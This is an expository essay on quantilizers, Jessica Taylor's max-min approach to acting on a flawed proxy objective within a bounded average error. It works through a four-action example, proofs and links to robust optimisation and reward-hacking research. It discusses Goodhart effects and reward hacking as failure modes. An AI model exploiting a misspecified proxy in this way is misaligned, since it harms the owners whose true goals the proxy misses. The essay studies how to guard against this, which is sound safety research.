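# Acting on a proxy objective when an adversary picks the true one within a bounded average error

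## The problem: a flawed proxy, an error budget and the option of doing nothing

Decision theory usually assumes that an agent knows its objective and only has to find the action that best achieves it. In January 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI safety, asked what an agent should do when its objective is partly wrong. The agent has a function that scores every available action, but its true objective is a different function, which it can't see. It knows only that the score is off by no more than a fixed amount on average over some reference distribution of actions. The agent plans for the worst case that this bound allows, and it may choose not to act.

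Taylor set this out in a short post, *Another view of quantilizers* (2016), with the subtitle "avoiding Goodhart's Law".

### Why the best-scoring action is suspect

People often use proxies for what they care about. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a 2026 philosophy paper, lists test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare and citation counts for good research. The real thing is hard to measure, and the proxy tracks it fairly well in the cases people have examined. Problems start when someone optimizes the proxy. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

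Taylor gives the example of a paperclip factory. Among ordinary factories, those that make more paperclips tend to be more useful to their owners. But a factory that makes an extremely large number of paperclips is probably a disaster for its owner, presumably because it has used up a lot of things the owner wanted for other purposes. The correlation holds among ordinary factories, and this one lies outside their range.

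Neth gives a numerical example based on a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. The value of the world is happiness plus beauty, x + y, and limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so an optimiser maximises x alone. If it starts from x = 3 and y = 3, where the total is 6, it gives up all the beauty and finishes near x = 4.25 and y = 0, with a total of about 4.25. But if it starts from x = 2 and y = 2, where the total is 4, the same finish is a slight improvement. Whether a bad proxy does harm therefore depends on what would have happened if everyone had left things alone. Taylor's problem includes this comparison with doing nothing.

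In that example the proxy fails because it leaves something out. Neth mentions two other ways to fail. A proxy can include the right features but weigh them wrongly, or it can measure something that merely correlates with what matters. Taylor's formulation describes only how large the errors are and where they occur, whatever their cause.

Where the proxy's errors fall matters a great deal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the law depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between the goal and the measure. When the tail is long, so that huge errors are rare but not negligibly rare, optimising the measure can work against the goal. The average error is a poor guide to the tail. For example, if an action comes up one time in a thousand, a proxy could overrate it by 1,000, be perfectly accurate everywhere else, and still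 be off by only 1 on average. An agent that seeks the highest score may pick such an action, since a very high score can come from a very good action or from a very large error.

### The ingredients

The *proxy objective*, g, and the *true objective*, f, are functions that each give every action a number. The true objective measures how well the agent really did. The agent knows g completely but has never seen f.

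The *base distribution*, γ (gamma), assigns a probability to each action, and Taylor measures the proxy's accuracy relative to it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces an earlier article by Taylor, describes one natural candidate, which is to weight actions by how likely a human is to take them. It also gives the example of a system built to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Profit is a fair guide to what the owners want across the trades that human investors normally make. It is a very poor guide for a trade that makes a fortune by crashing the market, but hardly anyone makes that trade, so the error there barely raises the average.

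That average is an *expectation*, the sum of each action's number multiplied by the action's probability. Taylor applies it to the size of the proxy's error, |g − f|, where the bars mean that an overestimate of 3 and an underestimate of 3 both count as 3. The result is the *L1 error*, written E_γ|g − f|, where the subscript shows that the probabilities come from γ. The *error budget*, k, is the maximum L1 error. The agent knows k, but how k is determined is a separate question. There is a rough reason to hope that k is small when γ describes human behaviour. *When to use quantilization*, a later essay on Taylor's idea, gives the intuition that people who write down an objective may forget some possible failures, but ought not to leave out the mistakes they often make themselves.

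The agent's *action distribution*, p, gives the probability that it takes each action, if it acts. An agent that always takes the same action is a special case in which p assigns that action probability 1. The agent's *probability of acting* is a. With probability 1 − a, it does nothing and receives 0.

### The statement

Taylor's problem is to choose a and p so as to solve

max over a and p of [ min over f of a · E_p[f] ], where f ranges over every function with E_γ|g − f| ≤ k.

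In this expression, E_p[f] is the true value the agent can expect when it draws its action from p. Multiplying by a accounts for the chance that it doesn't act. The minimum is taken over every true objective that fits the budget, so it gives the agent's worst case. The lowest value of E_p[f] is the *guaranteed value* of p, because the agent can't expect less under any of these objectives. The maximum is taken over a and p, so it gives the choice with the best worst case. This way of choosing is called *max-min*.

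The adversary is a planning device. No one has to be hostile, and in most applications no one is. The order of moves in the imagined game matters. The agent first commits to a and p, the adversary sees them and fixes f, and then the agent draws its action. The adversary therefore knows the probability of each action but not which one will be drawn. It must choose a single function f for all the actions, and every error counts against the same budget.

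Doing nothing is worth exactly 0. When a = 0, the whole expression is 0 whatever f is, so the adversary can't change it and the best guarantee can never fall below 0. This assumes that the agent is certain of the value of inaction, even though it is uncertain about everything else. It also means that the scores have to measure how much better or worse an action is than doing nothing. In ordinary expected-utility theory, adding a constant to every utility changes no choices. Here, subtracting 100 from every action's score can turn a good bet into one the agent should refuse, because the value of inaction stays at 0.

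### Four actions

A small case makes this concrete. There are four actions, and the error budget is k = 1.

| Action | Base probability | Proxy score | Largest error the budget allows if it all falls on this action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −2 | 2 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 3.33 |
| C | 0.15 | 6 | 6.67 |
| D | 0.05 | 20 | 20 |

The last column is the budget divided by the base probability. D's proxy score is more than three times the next highest, but its base probability is only 0.05, so an error of 20 on D adds 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the average error, which is the whole budget. An adversary can therefore set D's true value to 0 and leave A, B and C exactly as the proxy has them. An agent that always takes D has a guaranteed value of 0, the same as doing nothing.

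An agent that ignores the scores and copies the base distribution has an expected proxy score of 0.5 × (−2) + 0.3 × 2 + 0.15 × 6 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.5. The adversary can lower this by at most 1, because the agent weights the errors with the same probabilities that define the budget. The agent's worst-case expected true score is therefore 0.5, so by the max-min standard, copying is better than taking the action with a proxy score of 20.

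Randomising protects the agent only because the adversary must commit before the action is drawn. If the adversary could wait for the draw, it would use its entire error budget on the drawn action, making the true value −4 for A, about −1.33 for B, about −0.67 for C and 0 for D. The copying agent would then average −2.5 instead of 0.5.

The absolute value in |g − f| also matters. Without it, the budget would limit the plain average of g − f, and underestimates could offset overestimates. The adversary could make A truly worth 98, an underestimate of 100, and D worth −1,000, an overestimate of 1,020. The average would be 0.5 × (−100) + 0.05 × 1,020, which is still just 1. Larger errors could cancel in the same way, so an agent that favours D would have no lower bound on its true value. *When to use quantilization* examines a version in which hidden errors can have either sign and cancel, and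 finds that only an agent that copies the base distribution keeps any guarantee. With Taylor's absolute value, the same two errors give an average of 101, far over the budget.

The agent can do better than copying in the four-action case. Taylor proposes that the agent act as a *quantilizer*, which draws at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution as ranked by the proxy, and that it act only if this guarantees more than 0.

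### Where the max-min criterion comes from

The criterion is much older than the problem. Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) treats both Bayes solutions to a statistician's decision problem, which minimise an average risk, and minimax solutions, which minimise the maximum risk. Minimising the largest loss is the same as maximising the smallest gain, with the sign flipped. A Bayesian version of Taylor's problem would put probabilities on the possible true objectives and maximise the average. Her agent has no such probabilities, only a bound, which doesn't determine which of the permitted functions are likely.

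Wald also interpreted the decision problem as a zero-sum game between two players, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In the standard version, described in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Statistical game*, the players are nature and the statistician. The statistician may use a randomised decision rule, and the payoff is an expected loss. Taylor's p corresponds to the randomised rule and her adversary to nature.

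In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler introduced max-min expected utility, a theory of choice in which a person who can't settle on one probability model judges each option by its lowest expected utility across a set of models. Jin, Laeven and den Hertog (2025), in *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities*, describe this family of methods as robust "against malevolent nature". They explain that researchers in robust optimisation build the set, often from data, as a region of plausible distributions around an estimated one. Taylor's setup is similar in that it has a best guess and a limit on how far the truth can be from it. But in the robust optimisation work the payoffs are known and the probabilities are uncertain, while Taylor's agent knows the probabilities exactly, because it chose them, and doesn't know what the outcomes are worth.

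A smaller literature, called preference robust optimisation, also places the uncertainty in the objective, as Taylor does. Wu, Haskell and colleagues (2020), in *Preference Robust Optimization with Quasi-Concave Choice Functions in Multi-Attribute Decision-Making*, trace it to work by Fabio Maccheroni in 2002. A decision-maker's preferences are only partly known, so the analyst collects every preference function that fits the evidence and optimises against the worst of them. Benjamin Armbruster and Erick Delage, in 2015, built this set from facts such as that the person is risk averse or prefers one gamble to another. Jian Hu and Gevorg Stepanyan, in 2017, started from a reference utility function and allowed perturbations of it, which is closer to how Taylor treats g.

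Taylor's set of possible true objectives is looser in one respect than the sets in most preference robust models. Those models usually assume something about the shape of the unknown function, for example that more money is never worse, or that a mixture of two gambles is never worse than the poorer of the two. Such conditions tie the value of one option to the values of others. Taylor's f can be any function that fits the error budget, so the adversary can make D much worse without changing the value of C, even if the two actions are almost identical.

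## Reducing the problem to a single inner minimisation

Taylor's problem puts a minimum over true objectives inside a maximum over a and p. Even with four actions, infinitely many true objectives fit the budget, so we can't check them one at a time. Taylor reduces the problem in four short steps to one small minimisation, whose solution is a formula we can work out by hand.

### Only overestimates matter

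The adversary may choose any f whose average absolute distance from the proxy g is at most k, including functions that exceed g for some actions. Taylor first excludes these functions, because the worst f never exceeds g.

For any f that fits the budget, we can define f′(x) = min(f(x), g(x)). This changes f only where it is above g, and there f′ equals g, so the error falls to 0. No action's error grows, so f′ also fits the budget. Since f′ is never higher than f, E_p[f′] ≤ E_p[f] for every action distribution p. The adversary can therefore do at least as much harm with f′ as with f, so it loses nothing by considering only functions that stay at or below g.

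The four-action example, with k = 1, shows how an underestimate wastes the adversary's budget. Action A has a base probability of 0.5 and a proxy score of −2, and action D has a base probability of 0.05 and a proxy score of 20. Suppose the adversary sets the true value of A to −1 and of D to 10. The error of 1 on A uses 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 of the budget, and the error of 10 on D uses the other 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. But raising A from −2 to −1 can only help the agent. Returning A to −2 frees 0.5 of the budget, which is enough to lower D by another 10, to 0.

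This argument allows for proxies that underrate some good actions. Those errors don't appear in the worst case because the absolute value counts them towards the adversary's error budget, and the adversary gains nothing from them. In an earlier account of quantilizers, Taylor assumed a hidden cost that is never negative. Here the same condition follows from how the budget counts errors.

The second step is a change of variable. Define the *hidden cost* of an action as c(x) = g(x) − f(x), the amount by which the proxy overrates it. Since f never exceeds g, c is never negative, and |g − f| is just c. The budget becomes E_γ[c] ≤ k. It works in the other direction too: any non-negative c with an average of at most k gives an f = g − c that fits the original budget. So choosing f and choosing c are the same choice, and the problem is now

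max over a and p of [ min over c of a · E_p[g − c] ], where c ≥ 0 and E_γ[c] ≤ k.

### The probability of acting comes out of the minimum

The agent fixes a before the adversary moves, and a is somewhere between 0 and 1. Multiplying a list of numbers by a positive constant doesn't change which one is smallest, so the c that minimises E_p[g − c] also minimises a · E_p[g − c]. Taylor can therefore move a outside the minimum:

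max over a and p of a · [ min over c of E_p[g − c] ].

This works only because a can't be negative. A negative multiplier would reverse the order and turn the inner minimum into a maximum. When a = 0, the agent never acts and the product is 0 for every c, so 0 × (−∞) has to count as 0 if the inner minimum is minus infinity.

An agent that acts one time in ten therefore faces the same worst-case hidden cost as an agent that always acts, even though acting less often gives the adversary fewer chances to do harm. The budget is an average over γ, not over the agent's actual actions, so it doesn't depend on how often the agent acts.

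Let V(p) be the minimum that remains, which is the guaranteed value of p and does not depend on a. The problem is now to maximise a · V(p). For any given p, this is a straight line in a, so it is highest at one end of the interval from 0 to 1. If V(p) is 0.5, acting with probability 0.6 guarantees 0.3 and always acting guarantees 0.5, so the agent should always act. If V(p) is negative, any chance of acting makes the guarantee worse than 0, so a should be 0. If V(p) is exactly 0, all values of a tie. Taylor can therefore replace the interval with the values 0 and 1. Whether doing nothing is actually available and worth 0 is a separate question.

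*Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Mastin, Jaillet and Chin, 2014) uses the same kind of argument and calls it a standard observation in game theory. In that paper's problem, the adversary may randomise over cost scenarios, but its payoff is linear in the probabilities, so some single scenario always does as well as any mixture.

This argument does not extend to p, so we can't conclude from it that the agent should always take one particular action. If c were fixed, E_p[g − c] would be linear in p. But the adversary chooses c after it sees p, and it may answer a different p with a different c. The argument works for a because the adversary never changes c in response to a.

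### How the adversary spends its budget

The expected proxy score E_p[g] doesn't depend on the hidden cost c, so V(p) equals E_p[g] minus the largest expected hidden cost E_p[c] the adversary can arrange.

Think of the adversary as shopping for harm. Adding 1 to the hidden cost of action x uses up γ(x) of the budget and costs the agent p(x) in expectation. Each unit of budget spent on x therefore costs the agent p(x)/γ(x), which is the *probability ratio*: how many times likelier the agent is to take x than the base distribution is. This rate stays the same however much the adversary has already spent on x, so it has no reason to spread its purchases. It should spend everything on the action with the highest ratio. This gives

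V(p) = E_p[g] − k · max over x of p(x)/γ(x).

*Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment*, an essay that presents quantilization as a defence against a misspecified objective, describes an adversary that has bounded power to deceive the agent and might concentrate that power on one point. The formula identifies this point, which need not be the action with the highest proxy score, the rarest action, or the one the agent takes most often.

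The shopping argument is nearly a proof, but both directions are worth checking. Assume for now that there are finitely many actions and that γ gives positive probability to every action p uses. Let M be the largest probability ratio.

First, no adversary can cost the agent more than kM. Since p(x) is the probability ratio multiplied by γ(x),

E_p[c] = Σ p(x) · c(x) = Σ γ(x) · [p(x)/γ(x)] · c(x) ≤ M · Σ γ(x) · c(x) = M · E_γ[c] ≤ kM.

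The first inequality replaces every ratio with the largest one, which can't lower any term because c is never negative. The inequality could fail if hidden costs were negative, so the proof relies on Taylor's first step.

Second, the adversary can reach kM exactly. Let x* be an action whose ratio is M, and suppose the adversary sets c(x*) = k/γ(x*) and every other hidden cost to 0. The average cost under γ is γ(x*) · k/γ(x*) = k, so this fits the budget. The agent's expected loss is p(x*) · k/γ(x*) = kM. If several actions tie for the largest ratio, the adversary can divide the budget among them in any way and cause the same expected loss.

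Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use the same rewriting in a related reinforcement learning problem. They assume a known correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward under a reference policy. As in Taylor's problem, the agent's return is an average over its own behaviour, while the constraint on the adversary is an average over the reference policy's behaviour. They weight the reward by the ratio of the agent's behaviour probabilities to the reference policy's, which makes both averages run over the reference policy's behaviour and lets them solve the adversary's problem in closed form. Their answer also combines the expected proxy reward with a penalty for departing from the reference policy, but the penalty is different because their constraint is different.

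With small changes, the formula also holds for a continuum of actions. No single action may have positive probability, so p(x)/γ(x) becomes a ratio of densities, and the maximum becomes the smallest value that the ratio never exceeds, ignoring sets of actions with probability 0. The adversary may not be able to reach this value, but it can get as close as it likes by spreading the budget over a small region where the ratio is nearly that high. Diffractor, a pseudonymous researcher, proves a version for this setting in *infrafunctions and robust optimization*, as one case of a theorem that covers a family of error measures. The proof, on the companion page *Infrafunctions Proofs*, has the same two parts. The upper bound comes from Hölder's inequality, which in Taylor's case reduces to the fact that the average of a product is at most the average of one factor times the maximum of the other.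 An explicit worst-case function shows that the adversary can attain the bound.

Every action distribution p has a penalty of at least k. If p uses only actions that γ uses, the probability ratio averages to 1 under γ, so its maximum is at least 1. The maximum equals 1 only if the ratio is 1 everywhere, which means p equals γ. Copying γ therefore gives the smallest penalty, and any other distribution does better only if its expected proxy score is higher by more than the extra penalty.

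### Actions the base distribution never takes

Suppose p gives positive probability to an action x with γ(x) = 0. The adversary can set c(x) to any N, however large, and this adds 0 × N = 0 to the average error. The agent's expected loss from this action is p(x) · N, which grows without limit as N does, so V(p) is minus infinity.

For example, suppose we add a fifth action, E, with a proxy score of 30 and a base probability of 0. An agent that copies γ 99 per cent of the time and takes E the other 1 per cent has a slightly higher expected proxy score than a pure copier, but no guarantee on its true score. Even with k = 0, which forces the proxy to be exactly right about A, B, C and D, the adversary could make E as bad as it liked, because the budget doesn't limit the error on an action with base probability 0.

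Liu and colleagues likewise find that, under their correlation constraint, the adversary can make the reward arbitrarily poor where the reference policy never goes. Their theorem on improvement over the reference policy covers only policies that stay where the reference policy goes. Diffractor writes that an agent that believes only that the average error is small would be very wary of going where the reference distribution has little probability. If that distribution gives an action zero probability, Taylor's agent would rather do nothing than take any chance on it.

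### The formula applied to four actions

The formula gives the same values as the earlier arithmetic. Always taking D has a ratio of 1/0.05 = 20, so V(p) = 20 − 20 = 0. Copying γ has a ratio of 1 on every action, so V(p) = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Because the ratios for copying γ are all equal, it makes no difference which actions the adversary targets. It could lower the value of D by 20, of A by 2, or of every action by 1, and the agent's average would fall by 1 each time.

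An agent that tosses a fair coin between C and D has an expected proxy score of 13. Its ratio is 0.5/0.15, or about 3.33, on C and 0.5/0.05 = 10 on D. The adversary uses the whole budget on D and makes it worth 0, which lowers the agent's average by 10 and leaves a guaranteed value of 3. Splitting the budget equally would take about 3.33 off C and 10 off D, lowering the average by only about 6.67. The coin toss therefore guarantees more than always taking C, which guarantees about −0.67, or always taking D, which guarantees 0.

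The guarantee applies to the average over draws, not to each draw. In that worst case, the coin gives the agent an action worth 6 half the time and an action worth 0 the other half.

The largest ratio, M, also measures how much a mistake about k would lower the guarantee, because each extra unit of budget lowers V(p) by M. If the true budget were 1.3, the guarantee would fall from 3 to 0 for the coin-tossing agent, from 0.5 to 0.2 for the copier, and from 0 to −6 for the agent that always takes D.

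### If the adversary sees the draw

An adversary that can wait for the draw spends a full budget on whichever action comes up, as in the earlier example where the copying agent averaged −2.5. A drawn action x is then worth g(x) − k/γ(x), and the agent's expected value is

Σ p(x) · [g(x) − k/γ(x)] = E_p[g] − k · Σ p(x)/γ(x).

This differs from V(p) only in using the sum of the probability ratios instead of the largest one. An agent that copies a base distribution over n actions has n ratios of 1, so its penalty rises from k to nk. The new penalty also depends on how finely we divide the actions. If D were two versions of the same action, each with a base probability of 0.025, the copier's penalty would rise from 4 to 5 when the adversary sees the draw, but stay at 1 when the adversary has to commit.

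The new expression is also linear in p. It is a weighted average of the numbers g(x) − k/γ(x), so it can't exceed the largest of them. Some single action is therefore at least as good as any mixture, and randomising no longer helps. The table gives both values for the four actions with k = 1.

| Action distribution | Expected proxy score | Largest ratio | Value if the adversary commits first, V(p) | Value if the adversary sees the draw |
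|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | −2 | 2 | −4 | −4 |
| Always B | 2 | 3.33 | −1.33 | −1.33 |
| Always C | 6 | 6.67 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Always D | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy γ | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| C or D, half each | 13 | 10 | 3 | −0.33 |

For an agent that always takes the same action, the two values agree, since an adversary that knows p already knows what the agent will do. For the coin-tossing agent, they differ by more than 3. Against an adversary that sees the draw, no distribution over these four actions guarantees more than 0, so the agent might as well do nothing.

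Researchers in optimisation also distinguish between these two adversaries. In the usual version of the problem studied by Mastin and colleagues, the adversary sets the costs after seeing the chosen solution. In their randomised version, it knows the player's probabilities but not which solution was drawn. The player's worst-case expected regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best solution, is never higher in the randomised version than in the usual one. They mention security work by Korzhyk and colleagues in which this order of moves is realistic. A defender assigns guards to targets at random, and an attacker can learn how often each target is guarded but not where the guards will be on the day.

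The two adversaries are easy to confuse. Pokutta and Xu (2021), in *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited*, call an adversary "anticipatory" if its choice can depend on the current round's random draw, and they show that a published method for robust optimisation fails because it overlooks the distinction. In their counterexample, the task is to find a point x whose inner product with every vector in a certain set is at least 1. No such x exists, because the set contains both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and their inner products with any x are negatives of each other. The method generates vectors with a randomised learning algorithm, computes the best x against each one, and averages the answers. Each answer satisfies the constraint for its own vector, so the method's theorem implies that the average nearly satisfies the constraints for all of them, which is impossible. The learning algorithm's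 guarantee holds only if the other player can't see the current draw, but here the other player computes its answer from that draw.

In *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann study when random decisions beat deterministic ones. Their set-up includes the condition that the randomising device must be independent of every uncertain factor in the problem. For Taylor's agent, this means that the proxy's errors mustn't depend on the draw. The condition holds if the errors are oversights that the designers made when they wrote g, because those were there before the agent drew anything. It could fail if someone could tamper with the outcome after seeing the agent's choice, or predict its random numbers.

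## The best action distribution and why it is random

The agent's guaranteed score, V(p) = E_p[g] − kM, rises with the expected proxy score and falls by k for every unit of the largest probability ratio M. In the four-action example with k = 1, the quantilizer that picks C and D with equal probability guarantees 3. The quantilizer that picks C with probability 3/4 and D with probability 1/4 guarantees 4.5, more than any other action distribution.

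### What a quantilizer does

A *q-quantilizer* ranks the actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution γ, and draws one action from that part. An action x wholly inside the part has probability γ(x)/q, and an action wholly outside it has probability 0. When the boundary falls in the middle of an action, Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives that action whatever probability the higher-scoring actions leave over.

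In the example with q = 0.1, D has a base probability of 0.05, so the quantilizer takes it with probability 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. C ranks next, but only a third of its base probability fits into the top tenth, so it gets the remaining 0.5, which gives the fair coin. With q = 0.2 all of C fits, so C has probability 0.15/0.2 = 0.75 and D has 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, which is the biased coin. With q = 1 the agent copies the base distribution, and with q at or below 0.05 it always takes D.

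The fraction q measures base probability, not the number of actions. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory post, worries that a very capable system could fill the top of the list with thousands of variations on one dangerous action. That would work against an agent that picks evenly from the top tenth of a list, but not against a quantilizer whose base distribution describes what people do, because a thousand versions of D still have a combined base probability of 0.05.

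MIRI presented quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, in which an agent settles for any action that is good enough. A satisficer with a minimum score of 6 may take either C or D, and it may take D every time. A quantilizer has no such choice, because its definition fixes the probability of each action it keeps.

### The proof under a cap on the ratio

Taylor proved in 2015 that quantilizers achieve the highest expected proxy score under a limit on expected cost. The cost function c is unknown but never negative. Whatever c is, the agent's expected cost must be at most 1/q times the expected cost of sampling from the base distribution, or ten times if q = 0.1. Taylor's problem does not include an error budget.

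Taylor first shows that the limit on cost implies a cap on the probability ratio. Suppose some action x* had p(x*) > γ(x*)/q. Consider the cost function that equals 1/γ(x*) on x* and 0 on every other action. Its expected value under γ is γ(x*) · 1/γ(x*) = 1. Its expected value under p is p(x*)/γ(x*), which is more than 1/q, so p breaks the limit. Every permitted p must therefore satisfy

p(x) ≤ γ(x)/q for every action x.

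The converse holds too, by the same inequality that stopped the adversary from costing the agent more than kM.

The agent has a total probability of 1 to distribute and can give action x at most γ(x)/q. It should give the highest-scoring action its maximum, then the next highest, and continue until no probability is left. If a higher-scoring action were below its maximum while a lower-scoring one had some probability, the agent could raise its expected score by moving a little probability from the lower to the higher. The probability runs out when the actions at their maximum have a combined base probability of q, because their assigned probabilities then add up to q/q = 1. The resulting distribution is the q-quantilizer.

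This proof also supplies most of the argument for the 2016 problem. If an action distribution's largest ratio is M, the quantilizer for q = 1/M has a largest ratio no higher than M and an expected proxy score at least as high as the distribution's, so its guaranteed value is at least as high too. The agent therefore need only consider quantilizers. Carey states this as two theorems, which he credits to Taylor. A q-quantilizer guarantees at least E_p[g] − k/q, and for any other distribution with a largest ratio of 1/q, some permitted hidden cost keeps its value at or below that amount.

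### Finding q

Taylor's 2016 post says only that the solution is a q-quantilizer "for some q", and *When to use quantilization* discusses which kinds of proxy favour a high or low q but gives no equation for it. The derivation below works out q from the definitions and is not taken from either source.

If a quantilizer keeps only whole actions, its guaranteed value is

V = [Σ γ(x)g(x) − k] / q, where the sum runs over the actions it keeps.

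This is an average score with a fixed amount k subtracted from the total before dividing. Adding an action raises the guaranteed value only if the action's proxy score is higher than the guaranteed value so far. The agent therefore works down the ranking, adding actions until the next one would not raise the value.

With k = 1, keeping only D gives (1 − 1)/0.05 = 0. C's score of 6 is higher than 0, so the agent also keeps C, which gives (1 + 0.9 − 1)/0.2 = 4.5. B's score of 2 is lower than 4.5, so the agent stops with q = 0.2.

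At the stopping point, the guaranteed value also separates the actions the agent keeps from those it leaves out. Call this number the *threshold*, τ. If we put τ in place of V and multiply through by q, which is the total base probability of the actions scoring above τ, the formula becomes

E_γ[max(g − τ, 0)] = k.

The left side averages the excess of each action's proxy score over the threshold, counting actions at or below the threshold as 0. In the example, the excess is 1.5 for C and 15.5 for D, so the left side is 0.15 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 15.5 = 0.225 + 0.775 = 1. As τ rises towards the highest proxy score, the left side falls continuously to 0, so every positive k has exactly one τ.

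### The adversary's half of the problem

Linear programming gives a second route to the same equation, and it shows what the adversary is doing. The agent's problem is to

maximise Σ p(x)g(x) − kM, subject to p(x) ≤ Mγ(x) for every x, Σ p(x) = 1 and p(x) ≥ 0.

Every linear program has a partner, its *dual*, with one variable for each constraint. Call the variable for each cap c(x), and the variable for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 τ. The dual is then to

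minimise τ, subject to c(x) ≥ g(x) − τ and c(x) ≥ 0 for every x, and E_γ[c] ≤ k.

These c(x) are the hidden costs. The first constraint means that no action's true value, g(x) − c(x), is higher than τ. So in the dual, the adversary makes the highest true value as low as it can while keeping the average hidden cost under γ to at most k. The smallest average that brings every action down to τ or below comes from subtracting the excess g(x) − τ from each action above τ and leaving the others alone. This average is E_γ[max(g − τ, 0)], and the lowest τ the adversary can reach is the one that makes it equal to k.

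Neither the agent nor the adversary can improve on τ. If the adversary imposes this ceiling, no action has a true value above τ, so no action distribution has an expected true value above τ. Now suppose the agent draws from γ restricted to the actions scoring above τ. By the equation, Σ γ(x)g(x) over these actions equals qτ + k. Dividing by q gives an expected proxy score of τ + k/q, and subtracting the penalty k/q leaves a guaranteed expected true value of τ.

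Game theorists call this pair of choices an equilibrium. In the example, the adversary lowers C from 6 to 4.5 and D from 20 to 4.5, so the true values of the four actions become −2, 2, 4.5 and 4.5. The agent then has no preference between C and D, but always taking D would be a mistake because the adversary could then move its whole budget to D. Drawing C with probability 0.75 and D with probability 0.25 makes both probability ratios equal to 5, so the adversary gains nothing by shifting its budget between them.

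These are the only probabilities that guarantee the agent 4.5. Any probability on A or B would lower the agent's value against the levelled scores. If the ratios on C and D were unequal, the adversary could shift some of its allowed error to the action with the higher ratio and push the agent below 4.5. In general, if no action scores exactly τ, there is only one best action distribution, and it is random whenever two or more actions score above τ.

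The adversary can limit the agent to 4.5 without seeing p. Even if it had to choose the true objective first and announce it, levelling the scores would still be its best choice.

The quantilizer does better than τ whenever the proxy's errors are less harmful than in the worst case. In the example, if the proxy is exactly right, the quantilizer gets 9.5 on average, while an agent that always takes D gets 20.

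### How the answer changes with the budget

The table shows several quantilizers for the same four actions, with their guaranteed values under three error budgets.

| q | Probabilities | Expected proxy score | Guaranteed value at k = 0.5 | At k = 1 | At k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | D 1 | 20 | 10 | 0 | −20 |
| 0.1 | C 0.5, D 0.5 | 13 | 8 | 3 | −7 |
| 0.2 | C 0.75, D 0.25 | 9.5 | 7 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
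| 0.5 | B 0.6, C 0.3, D 0.1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | A 0.5, B 0.3, C 0.15, D 0.05 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

At k = 2, the best quantilizer also keeps B. The threshold is τ = 1, because B, C and D exceed it by 1, 5 and 19, and 0.3 × 1 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.05 × 19 = 2. The agent draws from the top half of the base distribution and guarantees a value of 5 − 4 = 1. With a much larger budget, τ would fall below 0, and the agent would do better not to act.

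At k = 0.5, always taking D is best. The adversary needs an average error of 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 to bring D down to C's level. Below that, D is the best action even in the worst case, so plain maximisation is optimal for any k up to 0.7. For any finite set of actions with a single top scorer, this limit is the top action's base probability multiplied by its lead over the next action.

This limit depends on how finely the base distribution spreads its probability. Suppose D is a hundred slightly different actions, each with a base probability of 0.0005 and a score very close to 20. The best quantilizer treats them as a group and still guarantees about 4.5 at k = 1. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action guarantees only about 20 − 1/0.0005, or −1,980. Carey points out that if the actions form a continuum, so that no single action has positive base probability, any agent that settles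 on one action has no lower bound on its value. Maximisation is then unsafe for any positive budget.

*When to use quantilization* suggests that copying the base distribution will be optimal for many proxies. By the equation, copying is optimal exactly when k is at least the average proxy score minus the lowest one, which in the example means k ≥ 1.5 − (−2) = 3.5. The guarantee from copying is then at most the lowest proxy score. So if the agent can do nothing and receive 0, copying is the right choice only if the lowest proxy score is at least 0.

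### Drawing an action

An agent doesn't need a list of all the actions if it can sample from the base distribution and score the samples. To estimate τ from N draws, it sorts the scores from highest to lowest and keeps a running total. After adding each score, it subtracts kN from the total and divides by the number of scores counted so far. It stops when the next score is no higher than the result, and uses that result as its estimate of τ. In 1,000 draws from the example, we would expect about 50 of D and 150 of C. With exactly these numbers and k = 1, the 50 draws of D give (1,000 − 1,000)/50 = 0, and adding the draws of C gives (1,900 − 1,000)/200 = 4.5.

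The agent then draws new actions from the base distribution until one scores above τ, and takes that action. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* describes much the same procedure for a model trained to imitate people. A reward model scores the samples, the user chooses a percentile, and the system discards samples until one beats that percentile's score. Carey says that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch arrived at quantilization independently in 2017 while working on planning. Their proxy was each policy's performance as predicted by a learned model of the world.

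On average, the agent needs 1/q fresh draws to find an action in the top q, which is 5 draws when q = 0.2 and a million when q is one in a million. Estimating τ takes even more, because a batch needs many draws above the threshold. Searching directly for high-scoring actions might save time, but the agent would no longer know how likely it is to take each one, and the guarantee depends on a cap on the probability ratio. Small values of q also weaken the guarantee, because the penalty is k/q. A q of one in a million is therefore worth choosing only if k is tiny compared with the top scores.

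Rare actions also make τ hard to estimate from samples. Suppose the base distribution includes a fifth action with a probability of one in a million and a proxy score of one million. It adds 1 to the average proxy score, as much as D does, and with k = 1 it raises the correct τ from 4.5 to almost 20. A batch of 1,000 draws will almost certainly miss it. The agent then loses some value but isn't exposed to a disaster, because its largest ratio stays near 5. Setting the cut-off too high is more dangerous. In the original example, a cut-off of 7 leaves only D and guarantees 0, while a cut-off of 1 keeps B, C and D and still guarantees 3.

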